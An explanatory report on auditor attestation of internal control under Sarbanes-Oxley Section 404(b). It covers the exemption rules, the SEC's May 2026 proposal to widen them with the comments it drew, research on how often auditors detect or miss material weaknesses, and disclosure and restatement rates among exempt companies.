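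In the same letter, management must state that it did not use the auditor's tests as a basis for its assessment. Without this rule, managers could leave the search for weaknesses to an auditor who knows the company less well. Investors might read much the same conclusion in the annual report, but only the auditor would have looked for weaknesses.

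## Which companies are exempt from auditor attestation, and how that was decided

Most public companies don't need an auditor to attest to their internal control. When Congress passed Section 404(b) in 2002, it made no exception for small companies. Congress and the SEC added exemptions one at a time between 2010 and 2020, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider one.

### The $75 million line

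The oldest exemption uses categories that the SEC created to set deadlines for annual reports. Until 2002 every company had 90 days after its year-end to file. That year the SEC set a shorter deadline for "accelerated filers", companies with a public float of at least $75 million that had been filing reports for at least a year. Many companies were by then announcing their quarterly earnings well before their reports were due, as the SEC (2026) recounts in its latest proposal. In 2005 the SEC gave the shortest deadline to "large accelerated filers", those with a public float of $700 million or more. Companies below $75 million became known as non-accelerated filers.

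The SEC used the same line when it put Section 404 into effect. Between 2003 and 2009 it repeatedly postponed compliance for non-accelerated filers, on the grounds that they "may have greater difficulty in preparing the management report". These companies began filing management reports for 2007, but they still had no attestation requirement when Congress took up the matter in 2010. Difficulty in preparing a report is a good reason for a delay, since a company that needs more time will eventually be ready, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent exemption from auditor attestation. Cost is the better argument for a permanent exemption, because more time does little to reduce it.

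Congress made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Section 989G exempted companies that are neither accelerated filers nor large accelerated filers by adding Section 404(c) to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress wanted to relieve smaller companies of a disproportionate cost, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research organisation whose members come from finance, business, law and universities.

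In Section 404(c), Congress tied the exemption to the SEC's filer definitions rather than to a fixed $75 million threshold, so the SEC can change which companies need an attestation by redefining "accelerated filer". The SEC did this in 2020, and its 2026 proposal would do it on a far larger scale.

In the same section of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told the SEC to study how it could reduce the burden on companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million. SEC staff reported in April 2011 that audit fees had risen steeply when companies first complied with Section 404, but that costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount after the PCAOB and SEC reforms of 2007. The staff recommended keeping the attestation requirement unchanged and making the work more efficient.

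This was the most carefully reasoned case against a wider exemption. If inefficient audits cause much of the cost, regulators can make audits more efficient and investors can keep the independent check. The study did not settle the debate, because even a reduced cost can be too high for a small company.

### Newly public companies

A year after the staff study, Congress created another exemption in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. The act exempts "emerging growth companies" from attestation and also lets them disclose less about matters such as executive pay. A company can keep this status for about five years after it first sells shares to the public. It loses the status sooner if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if it issues more than $1 billion of nonconvertible debt within three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer.

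Congress exempted emerging growth companies to encourage companies to go public by letting them take on the costs gradually. This reason has little to do with whether a company can afford an auditor. An emerging growth company might have a public float of $500 million, twice that of the largest companies for which SEC staff had just recommended keeping the requirement. The exemption also covers the years when investors have the shortest record by which to judge a company's accounts. It is temporary, however, and a company that stays private gives public investors no accounts at all.

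### Companies with little revenue

The third exemption began with a 2018 change to the definition of "smaller reporting companies," which may leave certain information out of their filings. The SEC raised the public float limit for this group from $75 million to $250 million. Until then, all smaller reporting companies had automatically been non-accelerated filers. Keeping that link under the higher limit would also have exempted hundreds of companies from attestation, so the SEC removed it.

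In March 2020 the SEC partly restored it. A company with annual revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million became a non-accelerated filer and no longer needed an attestation. The SEC reasoned that much of the cost of an attestation is fixed, so it does not shrink in proportion to the company. If a manufacturer with a hundred times the freezer maker's sales pays ten times as much for its attestation, the freezer maker still pays ten times as much relative to its sales. The SEC also argued that companies with little revenue generate little cash, so money they spend on compliance may come directly out of investment and hiring.

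In *Investor Protection*, the Consumer Federation of America objected that the SEC was exempting several hundred companies that were large despite their low revenue. It argued that the SEC had no credible support for its claim that the exemption would lead companies to raise more capital, and that there was compelling evidence that their financial reporting could become less reliable.

The two sides measured size differently, one by revenue and the other by public float. A company developing its first drug might have no revenue to pay an auditor with, even though outside investors have $600 million at stake in its public float. It has no sales to misstate, but it can still misstate its cash, its expenses and what it owes.

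The SEC shared some of the federation's concern and declined to exempt every smaller reporting company, even though doing so would have made the rules simpler. It feared that the accounts would become less reliable and investors' decisions less informed. A company with a public float between $75 million and $250 million therefore still needs an attestation if its revenue is $100 million or more, unless it is an emerging growth company.

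### The rules in force

The table shows the rules for companies that have been filing reports for at least a year. A newly listed company of any size is exempt from attestation until then.

| Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor attestation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | Any | Not required | |
| $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Not required | Freezer maker: public float $120 million, revenue $40 million |
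| $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more, established company | Required | Garden-centre chain: public float $90 million, revenue $300 million |
| $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million to under $1.235 billion, emerging growth company | Not required | Software company listed two years ago: public float $500 million, revenue $250 million |
| $700 million or more | Any | Required | |

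Of these three companies, only the garden-centre chain needs an attestation, although it has the smallest public float. The freezer maker would have needed one before 2020. The software company will need one when it stops being an emerging growth company, unless it qualifies for another exemption by then.

A company measures its public float once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. The limits for leaving a category are lower than those for entering it, so a small change in share price does not move a company back and forth between categories. The garden-centre chain would still need an attestation if its public float fell to $70 million, because it would become exempt only if the float fell below $60 million.

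In 2024, large accelerated filers made up 35.4% of companies and held 98.8% of all public float, according to the SEC. Accelerated filers made up another 12.7% of companies, and non-accelerated filers the remaining 51.9%. Non-accelerated filers are exempt, as are accelerated filers that are also emerging growth companies. The SEC's estimates imply that these two groups together make up about 54% of companies.

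### The proposal of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the accelerated filer and smaller reporting company categories. Every company would be either a large accelerated filer or a non-accelerated filer, and only large accelerated filers would need an auditor's attestation. To become a large accelerated filer, a company would need a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least five years of filing reports. It would calculate its public float from the average share price over ten trading days, so that one unusual day could not change its status.

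In the SEC's example, a company with a public float of $1.9 billion in 2025 and $2.3 billion in 2026 would still be exempt for 2026. If its float was $2.5 billion in 2027, it would need an attestation in that year's annual report, provided it had been filing reports for long enough. It could become exempt again only after two years in a row below $2 billion.

About 81% of companies would be non-accelerated filers, and they hold about 6.5% of all public float. Mondaq reports that the SEC estimates about 1,596 companies would no longer need auditor attestation. Based on the SEC's percentages, about 970 of these are large accelerated filers that would not meet the new conditions for that status. The other 630 or so are accelerated filers, whose category would disappear.

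One of the SEC's reasons is that it has never updated the $700 million limit. In 2005 about 18% of companies were above it, and they held nearly 95% of public float. Now about 35% are above it. If the limit were $2 billion, 19.2% of companies would be above it and would hold 93.5% of public float, close to the 2005 proportions.

This is a sound argument for raising the limit for large accelerated filers, but not for exempting accelerated filers. In 2005 the $700 million limit determined how quickly a company had to file, and the SEC required attestations from companies well below it. Restoring the 2005 proportions would not by itself exempt the garden-centre chain.

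The SEC bases its argument on cost, citing a 2025 GAO report that found complying with Section 404 is relatively more burdensome for smaller companies. It also notes that the number of companies filing annual reports on domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and it believes lower costs would persuade more companies to go public and stay public. Investors would then have more companies to choose from, and more information about them than private companies provide.

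The SEC concedes that investors would probably lose some benefits of attestation, including more reliable accounts and help in finding material weaknesses. It believes the savings justify this loss, and notes that a company could still buy an attestation voluntarily, as some exempt companies already do.

### What commenters told the SEC

Comments were due by July 20, 2026. Few of the main commenters objected to simpler categories. They disagreed mostly about whether $2 billion was the right limit and whether very large new companies should be exempt for five years.

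Companies that supported the wider exemption told the SEC that attestation takes money from investment and innovation. Some commenters submitted research suggesting that companies exempted under earlier changes had raised and invested more money without a detectable decline in the quality of their reporting. According to Mondaq, the researchers warned against applying that finding to the companies covered by the new proposal.

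The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business lobby, welcomed the two categories and the reduced disclosure but did not endorse $2 billion as the limit for attestation. It asked the SEC to find "the right threshold" through a cost-benefit analysis, or to scale the requirement in some other way. It also blamed part of the cost on the PCAOB's inspections of auditors. Like the SEC staff in 2011, the Chamber was suggesting that regulators could make attestation cheaper without abolishing it.

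Most groups speaking for investors opposed the proposal. AFREF (2026), the education fund of the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, urged the SEC not to adopt it. AFREF predicted that the proposal would raise companies' cost of capital, defeating its aim of saving them money. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, objected that investors would receive less information, and that it would be lower in quality and arrive later. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers and analysts, advised investors to ask the affected companies whether they planned to use the exemptions and whether their boards had considered the effect on investors.

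Audit firms have a financial interest in attestation because they sell it, but their trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, accepted that some requirements could be lighter. Its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) opposes a five-year exemption for newly public companies regardless of size and calls the proposal too broad. *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026), also from the Center, recommends clearer guidance and requirements that depend on a company's size, complexity and importance to the market. According to the Center's *ACC Comment Letter to the SEC* (2026), a council of audit committee members that advises the Center also thought the SEC might be going too far.

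NASBA (2026), which represents the state boards that license accountants, suggested two other checks on management's assessment if auditors no longer had to attest. A company's audit committee could certify that it had overseen the assessment, or inspectors like the PCAOB's could review the assessments of higher-risk companies. Both would cost less than auditing every company's controls, but they might not involve testing the controls.

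The law professor George S. Georgiev (2026) objected that, by his calculation, 58% fewer companies would need an attestation, and that the newly exempt would include some very large businesses. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already obtains an attestation, but it would become exempt because it was previously part of General Electric and has filed reports under its own name for less than five years. GE HealthCare and Reddit would also become exempt. Georgiev proposed that current large accelerated filers keep their status and that large businesses split off from public companies get a much shorter exemption.

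Under the SEC's proposal, a newly public company with a public float of $100 billion would need no attestation for five years, unlike an established company of the same size, which would need one every year. The SEC's argument about cost is hard to apply to a company that large. The SEC says that the five-year rule would delay attestation for only a small number of companies and that every new company needs time to adjust, but it asked commenters whether the largest new companies should comply sooner. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thought that the SEC had not justified exempting them. The SEC had cited its good experience with emerging growth companies, but those companies must have revenue below about $1.2 billion. The Committee noted that exceptionally large AI companies might soon go public, citing a June Reuters report that OpenAI had followed Anthropic in filing to do so.

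Georgiev also objected to the SEC's reliance on shares of public float. The SEC is reassured that companies accounting for 93.5% of public float would still need an attestation. For someone who owns a little of every company, only a small part of the portfolio would be affected. But someone with $20,000 in the garden-centre chain would lose the only independent opinion on its controls. Securities law generally requires each company to inform its own investors, which supports Georgiev's way of counting.

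The proposal may also face a challenge in court. Because Section 404(c) depends on the SEC's definitions, the SEC can argue that Congress let it decide which companies are exempt. Georgiev doubts that this power extends to exempting most of the companies that now need an attestation. He cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. AFREF also called the SEC's legal authority "tenuous".

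The SEC had not adopted a final rule by early November 2026. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* suggests it could do so as early as the first half of 2027.

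## Who finds the weaknesses, and what auditors miss

Auditors tell management about every material weakness before the annual report comes out, so the filing rarely shows who found one. To find out, researchers need the auditor's working papers, which are confidential.

### Who found the deficiencies in 2004 and 2005

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham obtained such records from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005, the first two years companies complied with Section 404. Their paper, *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), reports that auditors detected about three-fourths of the deficiencies that companies had not fixed by year-end. Auditors found most of these by testing controls. Companies also tended to rate deficiencies as less severe than their auditors did.

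The auditors found the deficiencies mainly by testing controls. An exempt company's auditor still checks the numbers in the accounts but can skip most tests of controls, so deficiencies are more likely to be missed without an attestation.

The disagreement over severity affects what investors learn, since a company has to disclose only material weaknesses. But the difference in ratings does not prove that managers were wrong. Managers have a reason to rate a problem too low, because they would have to announce a material weakness, and auditors have a reason to rate it too high, because investors may blame them for a weakness they dismissed.

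The three-fourths figure probably overstates the auditors' share of all deficiencies found during the year. Suppose a company's staff find 60 deficiencies by September and fix them all. At year-end 40 others remain, 30 found by the auditor and 10 by the staff. The auditor has found three-fourths of the unfixed deficiencies but only 30 of the total 100. Staff work with the controls all year, so they have more chances to find a deficiency while there is still time to fix it. A deficiency that the auditor finds in December will usually still be there on December 31.

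The figure also comes from an unusual period, when companies were assessing their controls under Section 404 for the first time, without the guidance that the SEC gave managers in 2007. The share of companies reporting material weaknesses fell from 15.7% in the first year to 10.3% in the second, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so conditions were changing quickly even within the period that Bedard and Graham studied. Managers have since had two decades of practice and may now find more faults themselves. Auditors may now find fewer, because the PCAOB's first standard, which they followed in 2004 and 2005, required more procedures than the current one.

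Managers in the study also knew that an auditor would test the controls after them. Some may have searched harder to avoid the embarrassment of the auditor finding something they had missed, while others may have searched less because they expected the auditor to catch it. The study therefore does not show how many deficiencies the same managers would have found without an auditor testing the controls, as at an exempt company.

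It is also sometimes unclear who found a weakness. If an auditor's question about returns leads the freezer maker's controller to discover that no procedure exists, both contributed, but a researcher has to credit one or the other.

Even with these reservations, the result is hard to reconcile with the complaint that auditors merely repeat management's work. Management had already assessed the controls at these companies, or was doing so, and auditors still found many deficiencies that management had not.

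### Favourable opinions before restatements

Bedard and Graham could count only the deficiencies that somebody found. Restatements can help find those that were missed, because when a company corrects its published figures, anyone can check what the auditor wrote about its controls when the figures first came out.

*The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) compared 53 American companies that restated their accounts with 53 that did not. All were accelerated or large accelerated filers, and the sample covers 2005 to 2018. Only 34% of the restating companies had received an adverse opinion on ICFR during the misstated period or the year before it. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which, according to GAO's account of the study, the auditor revised after the problem became public.

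Adverse opinions were six times as common among the companies that restated their accounts as among those that did not. GAO puts the gap at 28.3 percentage points, which corresponds to 18 of the 53 restating companies and 3 of the 53 others. Radu and Segalin Zanella conclude that auditors are "somewhat effective" at warning the public. That seems fair, although about two-thirds of the restating companies received no adverse opinion.

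With so few companies, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. A restatement also does not prove that a material weakness existed, since a company with good controls can occasionally misapply a difficult accounting rule.

Judging auditors by restatements also tends to leave their successes out of the sample. Suppose the freezer maker's auditor discovers in October that the supplier accountant can pay a new supplier without approval. The company corrects the software in November, the auditor tests the new control and gives a favourable opinion, and no false payment reaches the accounts. The attestation has worked, but because the company never restates, it is not among the 53. The companies that do restate are disproportionately those where the auditor found no weakness or found one too late.

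An adverse opinion is also a poor predictor of restatement, even though it is more common among companies that restate, because material restatements are rare. The average rate for accelerated filers was 2.7% a year between 2014 and 2016, according to SEC figures reproduced by GAO. At that rate, about 27 of 1,000 such companies would restate in a year. If 34% of those 27 had received an adverse opinion, that would be about 9 companies. If 3 in 53 of the other 973 had also received one, that would be another 55. Only about one in seven adverse opinions would then belong to a company that restated.

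This rough calculation fits a Center for Audit Quality finding, which GAO also cites, that reports of ineffective ICFR do not predict restatements. The other 55 opinions may still be correct, because many companies with a material weakness will fix it in time or avoid a restatement by luck.

In the Center's data, 97% of reports on ICFR issued within a year of the announcement of a material restatement disclosed at least one material weakness. This suggests that a weakness is easier to recognise in hindsight than to find before the error causes harm.

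The record on fraud is similar. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), whose study GAO summarises, examined 127 frauds that came to light through lawsuits and enforcement actions between 2005 and 2010. Auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 of these cases, or 28%. The study found that such reports predicted the discovery of a fraud within three years. *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017), the American Accounting Association's press release about the study, presents Section 404(b) as an early warning of corporate fraud, but auditors gave no such warning in 91 of the 127 cases.

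### Weaknesses that auditors find late

Some of the weaknesses that auditors miss are found a year or more later. Calvin (2017), in the Duke University doctoral dissertation *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, examined 8,648 annual reports from 2004 to 2013. Companies that received an adverse opinion in one year were more likely to disclose previously unidentified weaknesses in the next. These new weaknesses were associated with misstatements in the first year's accounts, which suggests that the weaknesses already existed that year.

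Calvin's explanation is that auditors run short of time and staff. Suppose the freezer maker's auditor finds in January that the billing control has failed, and the annual report is due in a few weeks. The PCAOB's standards let the auditor judge whether to test more controls in response, and the auditor may reasonably put off the old stock until next year's audit. A further weakness would not change the opinion, which is already adverse. But investors would read about the billing and not about the stock, where the accounts might already be wrong.

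Calvin also checked whether auditors of companies that restated had reported a weakness in the same part of the accounts as the error. They had done so in the same year in only about 4% of cases. In about another 30%, a matching weakness appeared within the next three years, most often in the first. In the remaining 66%, none appeared in that time.

The 4% does not measure the auditors' success rate. An auditor who knows the billing control has failed will check more invoices and will usually catch a material error before the company publishes its accounts. Calvin interprets the figure this way. The errors that reach the published accounts are therefore mostly in places where the auditor had no reason to be suspicious. Some of the later matches may also make the auditors look better than they were, since a company that has just discovered a revenue error will naturally report a weakness in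 its revenue controls.

Calvin cites earlier research with similar results. Rice and Weber (2012) found that in most cases, companies had disclosed no material weakness during the misstated period. By 2015 the pattern worried Jeanette Franzel, a PCAOB board member. She observed that auditors seemed to be getting better at detecting material weaknesses but were failing to identify more of the ones that led to misstatements. She asked academics to find out whether auditors and managers were identifying and disclosing all the weaknesses they should.

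### What inspectors find in auditors' files

The PCAOB judges auditors without waiting for a restatement. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion.

Control audits became a priority for inspectors soon after the PCAOB relaxed its standard in 2007. According to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, the PCAOB was concerned by 2009 that firms were applying the new standard improperly. Auditors were also issuing fewer adverse opinions, possibly because companies' controls were improving, but the SEC speculated that auditors were systematically failing to detect and report material weaknesses. The PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

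In 2010, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion on ICFR in 46 of 309 audits, or 15%, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits*, adds that inspectors found other deficiencies in the control audit in another 16% of cases. The PCAOB (2012) reported that 32 of the 46 failures involved at least two of the common faults it listed.

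A common fault was relying on a report from the company's software without checking its accuracy. An auditor could watch the freezer maker's controller review the list of old models, see his signature on every copy and conclude that the control works, without discovering that the ages on the list are wrong. Other auditors relied too readily on work by the company's own staff, or found a deficiency but did not properly consider how serious it was.

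Recent inspection results are harder to interpret because the headline figures combine audits of financial statements with audits of controls. Part I.A of each inspection report lists the audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the financial statements, on ICFR or on both. Across all inspected firms, the share of audits in Part I.A fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the American Accounting Association (2025). But the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists control audits among the areas with recurring deficiencies from 2022 to 2024.

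The four largest firms, whose clients make up about 80% of the American stock market's value, have improved much faster. Inspectors put 26% of their audits in Part I.A in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025, or about 20 of 256 audits. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* reports 2025 rates of 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. Ernst & Young's rate was 37% in 2023.

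The steep fall is surprising because, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out, one would expect progress to slow as the rate neared zero, but it accelerated. Ernst & Young credits its investments in technology and staff, and the PCAOB had attributed the previous year's improvement partly to its own "focused efforts". The firms may well be doing better audits. They may also have become better at documenting what inspectors look for, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. We can't tell from the rates alone which of these explanations is right.

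Smaller firms have more room to improve. PCAOB inspectors placed nine of the 27 Grant Thornton audits they reviewed in 2025 (33%) in Part I.A of the firm's inspection report. The faults were mainly in how the firm tested controls and the figures themselves, in areas such as revenue and inventory, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. In October 2026, the PCAOB's staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

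These percentages do not apply to audits in general, because the PCAOB chooses only some of the audits it reviews at random. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that it reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025. At Deloitte, different results in three or four audits would have been enough to double the rate or bring it down to zero.

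An audit in Part I.A may also have reached the right answer. If an auditor approves the freezer maker's billing control after looking at five invoices instead of 40, the opinion lacks support, but the control may still work. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* makes this point on behalf of the audit firms, and notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is useful evidence that inspection findings rarely expose false accounts, but weaker evidence about controls, because a company can have a material weakness for years without restating anything.

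Inspections seem to have made auditors test more. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors' hours testing controls at the company rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and attributed the increase to the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed. Both could be right if auditors had previously been doing less than the standard required.

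### Why auditors miss weaknesses

Auditors may fail to report a material weakness because they never considered the relevant control, tested it badly, or found the fault but judged it too minor to report.

In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Daniel Aobdia, Preeti Choudhary and Gil Sadka use confidential PCAOB data to study why restatements so often come without an earlier warning. The data cover control deficiencies at audited companies, including those too minor to disclose, and the faults inspectors found in the control audits. A significant reason for the missing warnings, which they say others had overlooked, is that auditors did not identify the relevant controls to evaluate.

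This kind of failure is hard to correct with more testing. If the freezer maker's auditor doesn't know that distributors can return freezers, a sample of 400 invoices will help no more than a sample of 40. The auditor's opinion will be well supported for every control the auditor considered, but it won't cover the missing one. Management's own evaluation had failed in the same way.

A second version of the paper, *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, links these failures to auditors' incentives and a lack of expertise in auditing controls. It suggests that firms should assign more experienced and better motivated people to the work. This link comes from exploratory analyses, so it is less certain than the main finding. It is plausible because junior staff do much of the testing in a typical audit, and noticing that a control is missing takes more experience than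 following a list to check for signatures.

Auditors can misjudge severity as well. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, tested experimentally how knowing management's rating of a problem affects the auditors' own rating. In practice, management usually rates the problem first. The controller at the freezer maker would show the auditor the early billing and explain that he considers it a lesser deficiency.

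In the experiment, knowing management's rating influenced the auditors' own initial assessments. The researchers designed the experiment to separate intentional use of the rating from an unintentional effect, and found that the effect was unintentional. They attribute it to the "curse of knowledge", a bias in which people cannot ignore information they already have, even when they are supposed to reach an independent view. An auditor who has heard the phrase "lesser deficiency" finds it easier to think of reasons why the problem is minor.

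The researchers also tested a remedy, asking auditors to evaluate and write down separately how likely the problem was to cause an error in the accounts and how large that error could be. This reduced management's influence. An auditor who has to write that the billing fault could affect any invoice in December, and that December's invoices come to $3.3 million, will find it harder to agree that the problem is small.

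The effect may be weaker in real audits. The experiment measured initial assessments, which a senior colleague would normally review, and experienced auditors may be better at discounting what managers tell them. The experiment also took place under the 2004 standard, although auditors today still talk to managers and can still learn the managers' ratings before forming their own.

If the effect does persist in practice, Bedard and Graham's finding on severity may understate the gap between managers and auditors who have heard nothing from management. They found that companies rated deficiencies as less severe than their auditors did, but some of those auditors would already have known the companies' ratings and moved towards them.

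### Three-fourths of what anyone found

Auditors found about three-fourths of the unfixed deficiencies in Bedard and Graham's study, but only about a third of the restating companies had received a warning from their auditor. Both results can be true because the first is a share of only the deficiencies that somebody found, while the second is a rough measure of how often auditors issued warnings at companies whose controls had probably failed.

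Auditors can find most of the known material weaknesses and still miss most of those that exist. Suppose 100 companies each have one material weakness at year-end. Managers find 10 of the weaknesses, auditors find another 30, and nobody finds the remaining 60. The auditors have found three-fourths of the known weaknesses but only 30% of those that exist. Attestation raises the number of companies that disclose a weakness from 10 to 40, a large improvement, but most of the weaknesses still go unreported.

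The actual proportions are unknown, since nobody can count the weaknesses that caused no error. The example also assumes that managers would have found the same 10 without an auditor. At an exempt company, the auditor may still find a material weakness while examining the accounts, and must then report it in writing to management and the audit committee. Exemption therefore would not leave all 30 undiscovered.

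An exempt company does lose the additional testing of controls. These tests are good at exposing a control that exists but doesn't work, such as the freezer maker's approval of new suppliers. They are much less likely to expose a risk that neither management nor the auditor has thought of, such as the distributors' returns.

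## How often exempt companies report weaknesses

Exempt companies disclose material weaknesses far more often than other companies, even though they don't undergo the auditor's extra tests of controls, which might uncover more. In a typical year, about 40% of non-accelerated filers report ineffective ICFR, compared with about 9% of accelerated filers and 4% of large accelerated filers.

These are raw disclosure rates, the share of all companies in a group that report a material weakness. They don't show how many companies have a weakness and fail to report it. For that we need the conditional disclosure rate, which is the share that reported a weakness among companies that have one or later prove to have had one. This rate has to be estimated, while raw rates can be counted from annual reports.

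### Raw disclosure rates

The table gives the share of companies with ineffective ICFR in each year, according to the SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020). The figures for non-accelerated filers come from management's reports, and the others from auditors' reports.

| Year | Non-accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | Large accelerated filers |
|---|---|---|---|
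| 2014 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| 2015 | 41.2% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| 2016 | 38.3% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| 2017 | 40.2% | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| 2018 | 40.3% | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| Average | 40.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |

The gap persisted after 2018. Audit Analytics, a company that collects data from SEC filings, found in *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) that management reported ineffective ICFR in 41.0% of reports without an attestation for fiscal 2020 and 38.4% for fiscal 2021. Auditors gave adverse opinions in 5.8% of attestations for 2021.

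Exempt companies probably do have more weaknesses. Most of these companies are small, and work is hard to divide within a small finance team. A shortage of trained accounting staff appeared in 71.5% of adverse management reports for 2021, and in 48.7% of adverse auditor opinions. The next most common problem in management's reports was that one person had incompatible duties, as with the wholesaler's bookkeeper who both entered and approved payments.

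Management hardly needs to search for weaknesses such as having too few accountants. A company can report that weakness and still not know that its software lets an accountant pay a fake supplier. It would count as having disclosed a weakness, although investors would have learned only about the obvious one.

Exempt companies also take longer to repair their controls. This raises their raw rate of reported weaknesses, because a weakness that lasts four years can appear in four annual reports. Among non-accelerated filers with ineffective ICFR in 2018, 70% had also reported ineffective ICFR for 2017, and 40% had reported it four years in a row. The figures for accelerated filers were 39% and 11%.

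Munsif and Singhvi (2014), whom the SEC cites, found a similar difference in an earlier period. Of 160 non-accelerated filers that disclosed a material weakness in 2008, 49 reported none in 2009, compared with 64 of 83 accelerated filers. The true difference may be larger, since no auditor had to confirm that the 49 exempt companies had fixed their controls.

The raw rates include some companies that first reported effective ICFR. The SEC counted the last amended report for each year, so a company that changed its conclusion after finding an error appears in the table as having disclosed a weakness. The SEC does not say how many companies did this.

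### How a high raw rate can hide more weaknesses

Suppose 45 of every 100 exempt companies have a material weakness, and 30 of those 45 report it. Suppose also that 10 of every 100 companies with an auditor attestation have a material weakness, that 8 of those 10 report it, and that no company in either group reports a weakness it doesn't have.

| | 100 exempt companies | 100 companies with an attestation |
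|---|---|---|
| Have a material weakness | 45 | 10 |
| Report it (raw disclosure rate) | 30 | 8 |
| Have one but report effective ICFR | 15 | 2 |
| Conditional disclosure rate | 67% | 80% |
| Reports of effective ICFR that are wrong | 15 of 70 (21%) | 2 of 92 (2%) |

Exempt companies report almost four times as many weaknesses as companies with an auditor attestation. However, a third of the exempt companies that have weaknesses don't report them, compared with a fifth of the companies that have weaknesses and an attestation.

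The raw rate is the share of companies with a weakness multiplied by the conditional disclosure rate. For the exempt companies, 45% times two-thirds is 30%. Someone who knows only the 30% can't work out the other two figures, because it could equally come from a group in which 30% of companies have a weakness and all disclose it, or one in which 90% have a weakness and only a third disclose it.

The bottom row of the table matters most to an investor reading a single report. A report of effective ICFR is less reliable when it comes from a group with many weaknesses, even if managers in that group are just as good at finding and admitting them. If the exempt companies had the same 80% conditional rate as the others, 36 of the 45 weak companies would report their weakness and 9 would not, so 9 of the 64 favourable reports, or 14%, would still be wrong.

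### Checking reports after a restatement

One way to estimate how often companies with a weakness report it is to start with companies that probably had one. Sarah Rice and David Weber describe this method in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011). They selected companies that had restated their accounts and had identifiable weaknesses when the errors occurred, then checked whether the original internal control reports had disclosed those weaknesses.

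Conditional rates measured in this way are low even with an attestation. DeFond and Lennox (2017), cited by the SEC, found that in 2010 auditors had disclosed no material weakness alongside 96% of the accounts that companies later restated, a share that fell to 91% by 2013. The 80% in the invented example is therefore high, at least for weaknesses that end in a restatement. A proper comparison of the two groups would need the same figure for exempt companies of similar size and complexity.

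GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) cites a 2009 Audit Analytics study of companies that had reported effective ICFR. Those without an auditor attestation restated their accounts at a rate 46% higher than those with one. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 companies with an attestation later restated, 73 of every 1,000 without one would.

This is evidence that a favourable report is less reliable when only management has checked the controls. It is weaker evidence that exempt managers omit a larger share of their companies' weaknesses because, as the example shows, a group with more weak companies will have more wrong reports of effective ICFR even when its conditional rate is the same.

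### Restatements by type of company

If exempt companies were failing to report many serious weaknesses, they might also restate more often. The table shows the share of companies in each group that restated a given year's accounts to correct a material misstatement. The 2014–2016 averages come from the SEC's 2019 analysis, as reproduced by GAO, and the later ones from the SEC's 2020 final rule. Emerging growth companies, which are newly public and exempt for up to five years, have their own row, and the SEC left them out of the non-accelerated and accelerated groups.

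| Type of company | 2014–2016 | 2014–2017, updated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filers | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Accelerated filers | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Large accelerated filers | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Emerging growth companies | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Non-accelerated filers were more than four times as likely as accelerated filers to report a weakness, but the two groups restated their financial statements about equally often. Emerging growth companies restated more often, which may have as much to do with their being young companies as with the lack of auditor attestation.

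The SEC also compared companies with less than $100 million of revenue. For 2014 to 2016, the rates were 3.0% for accelerated filers, 3.2% for non-accelerated filers and 4.5% for emerging growth companies. The exempt groups had slightly higher rates, but the SEC warned that the samples were too small to distinguish reliably between such low rates.

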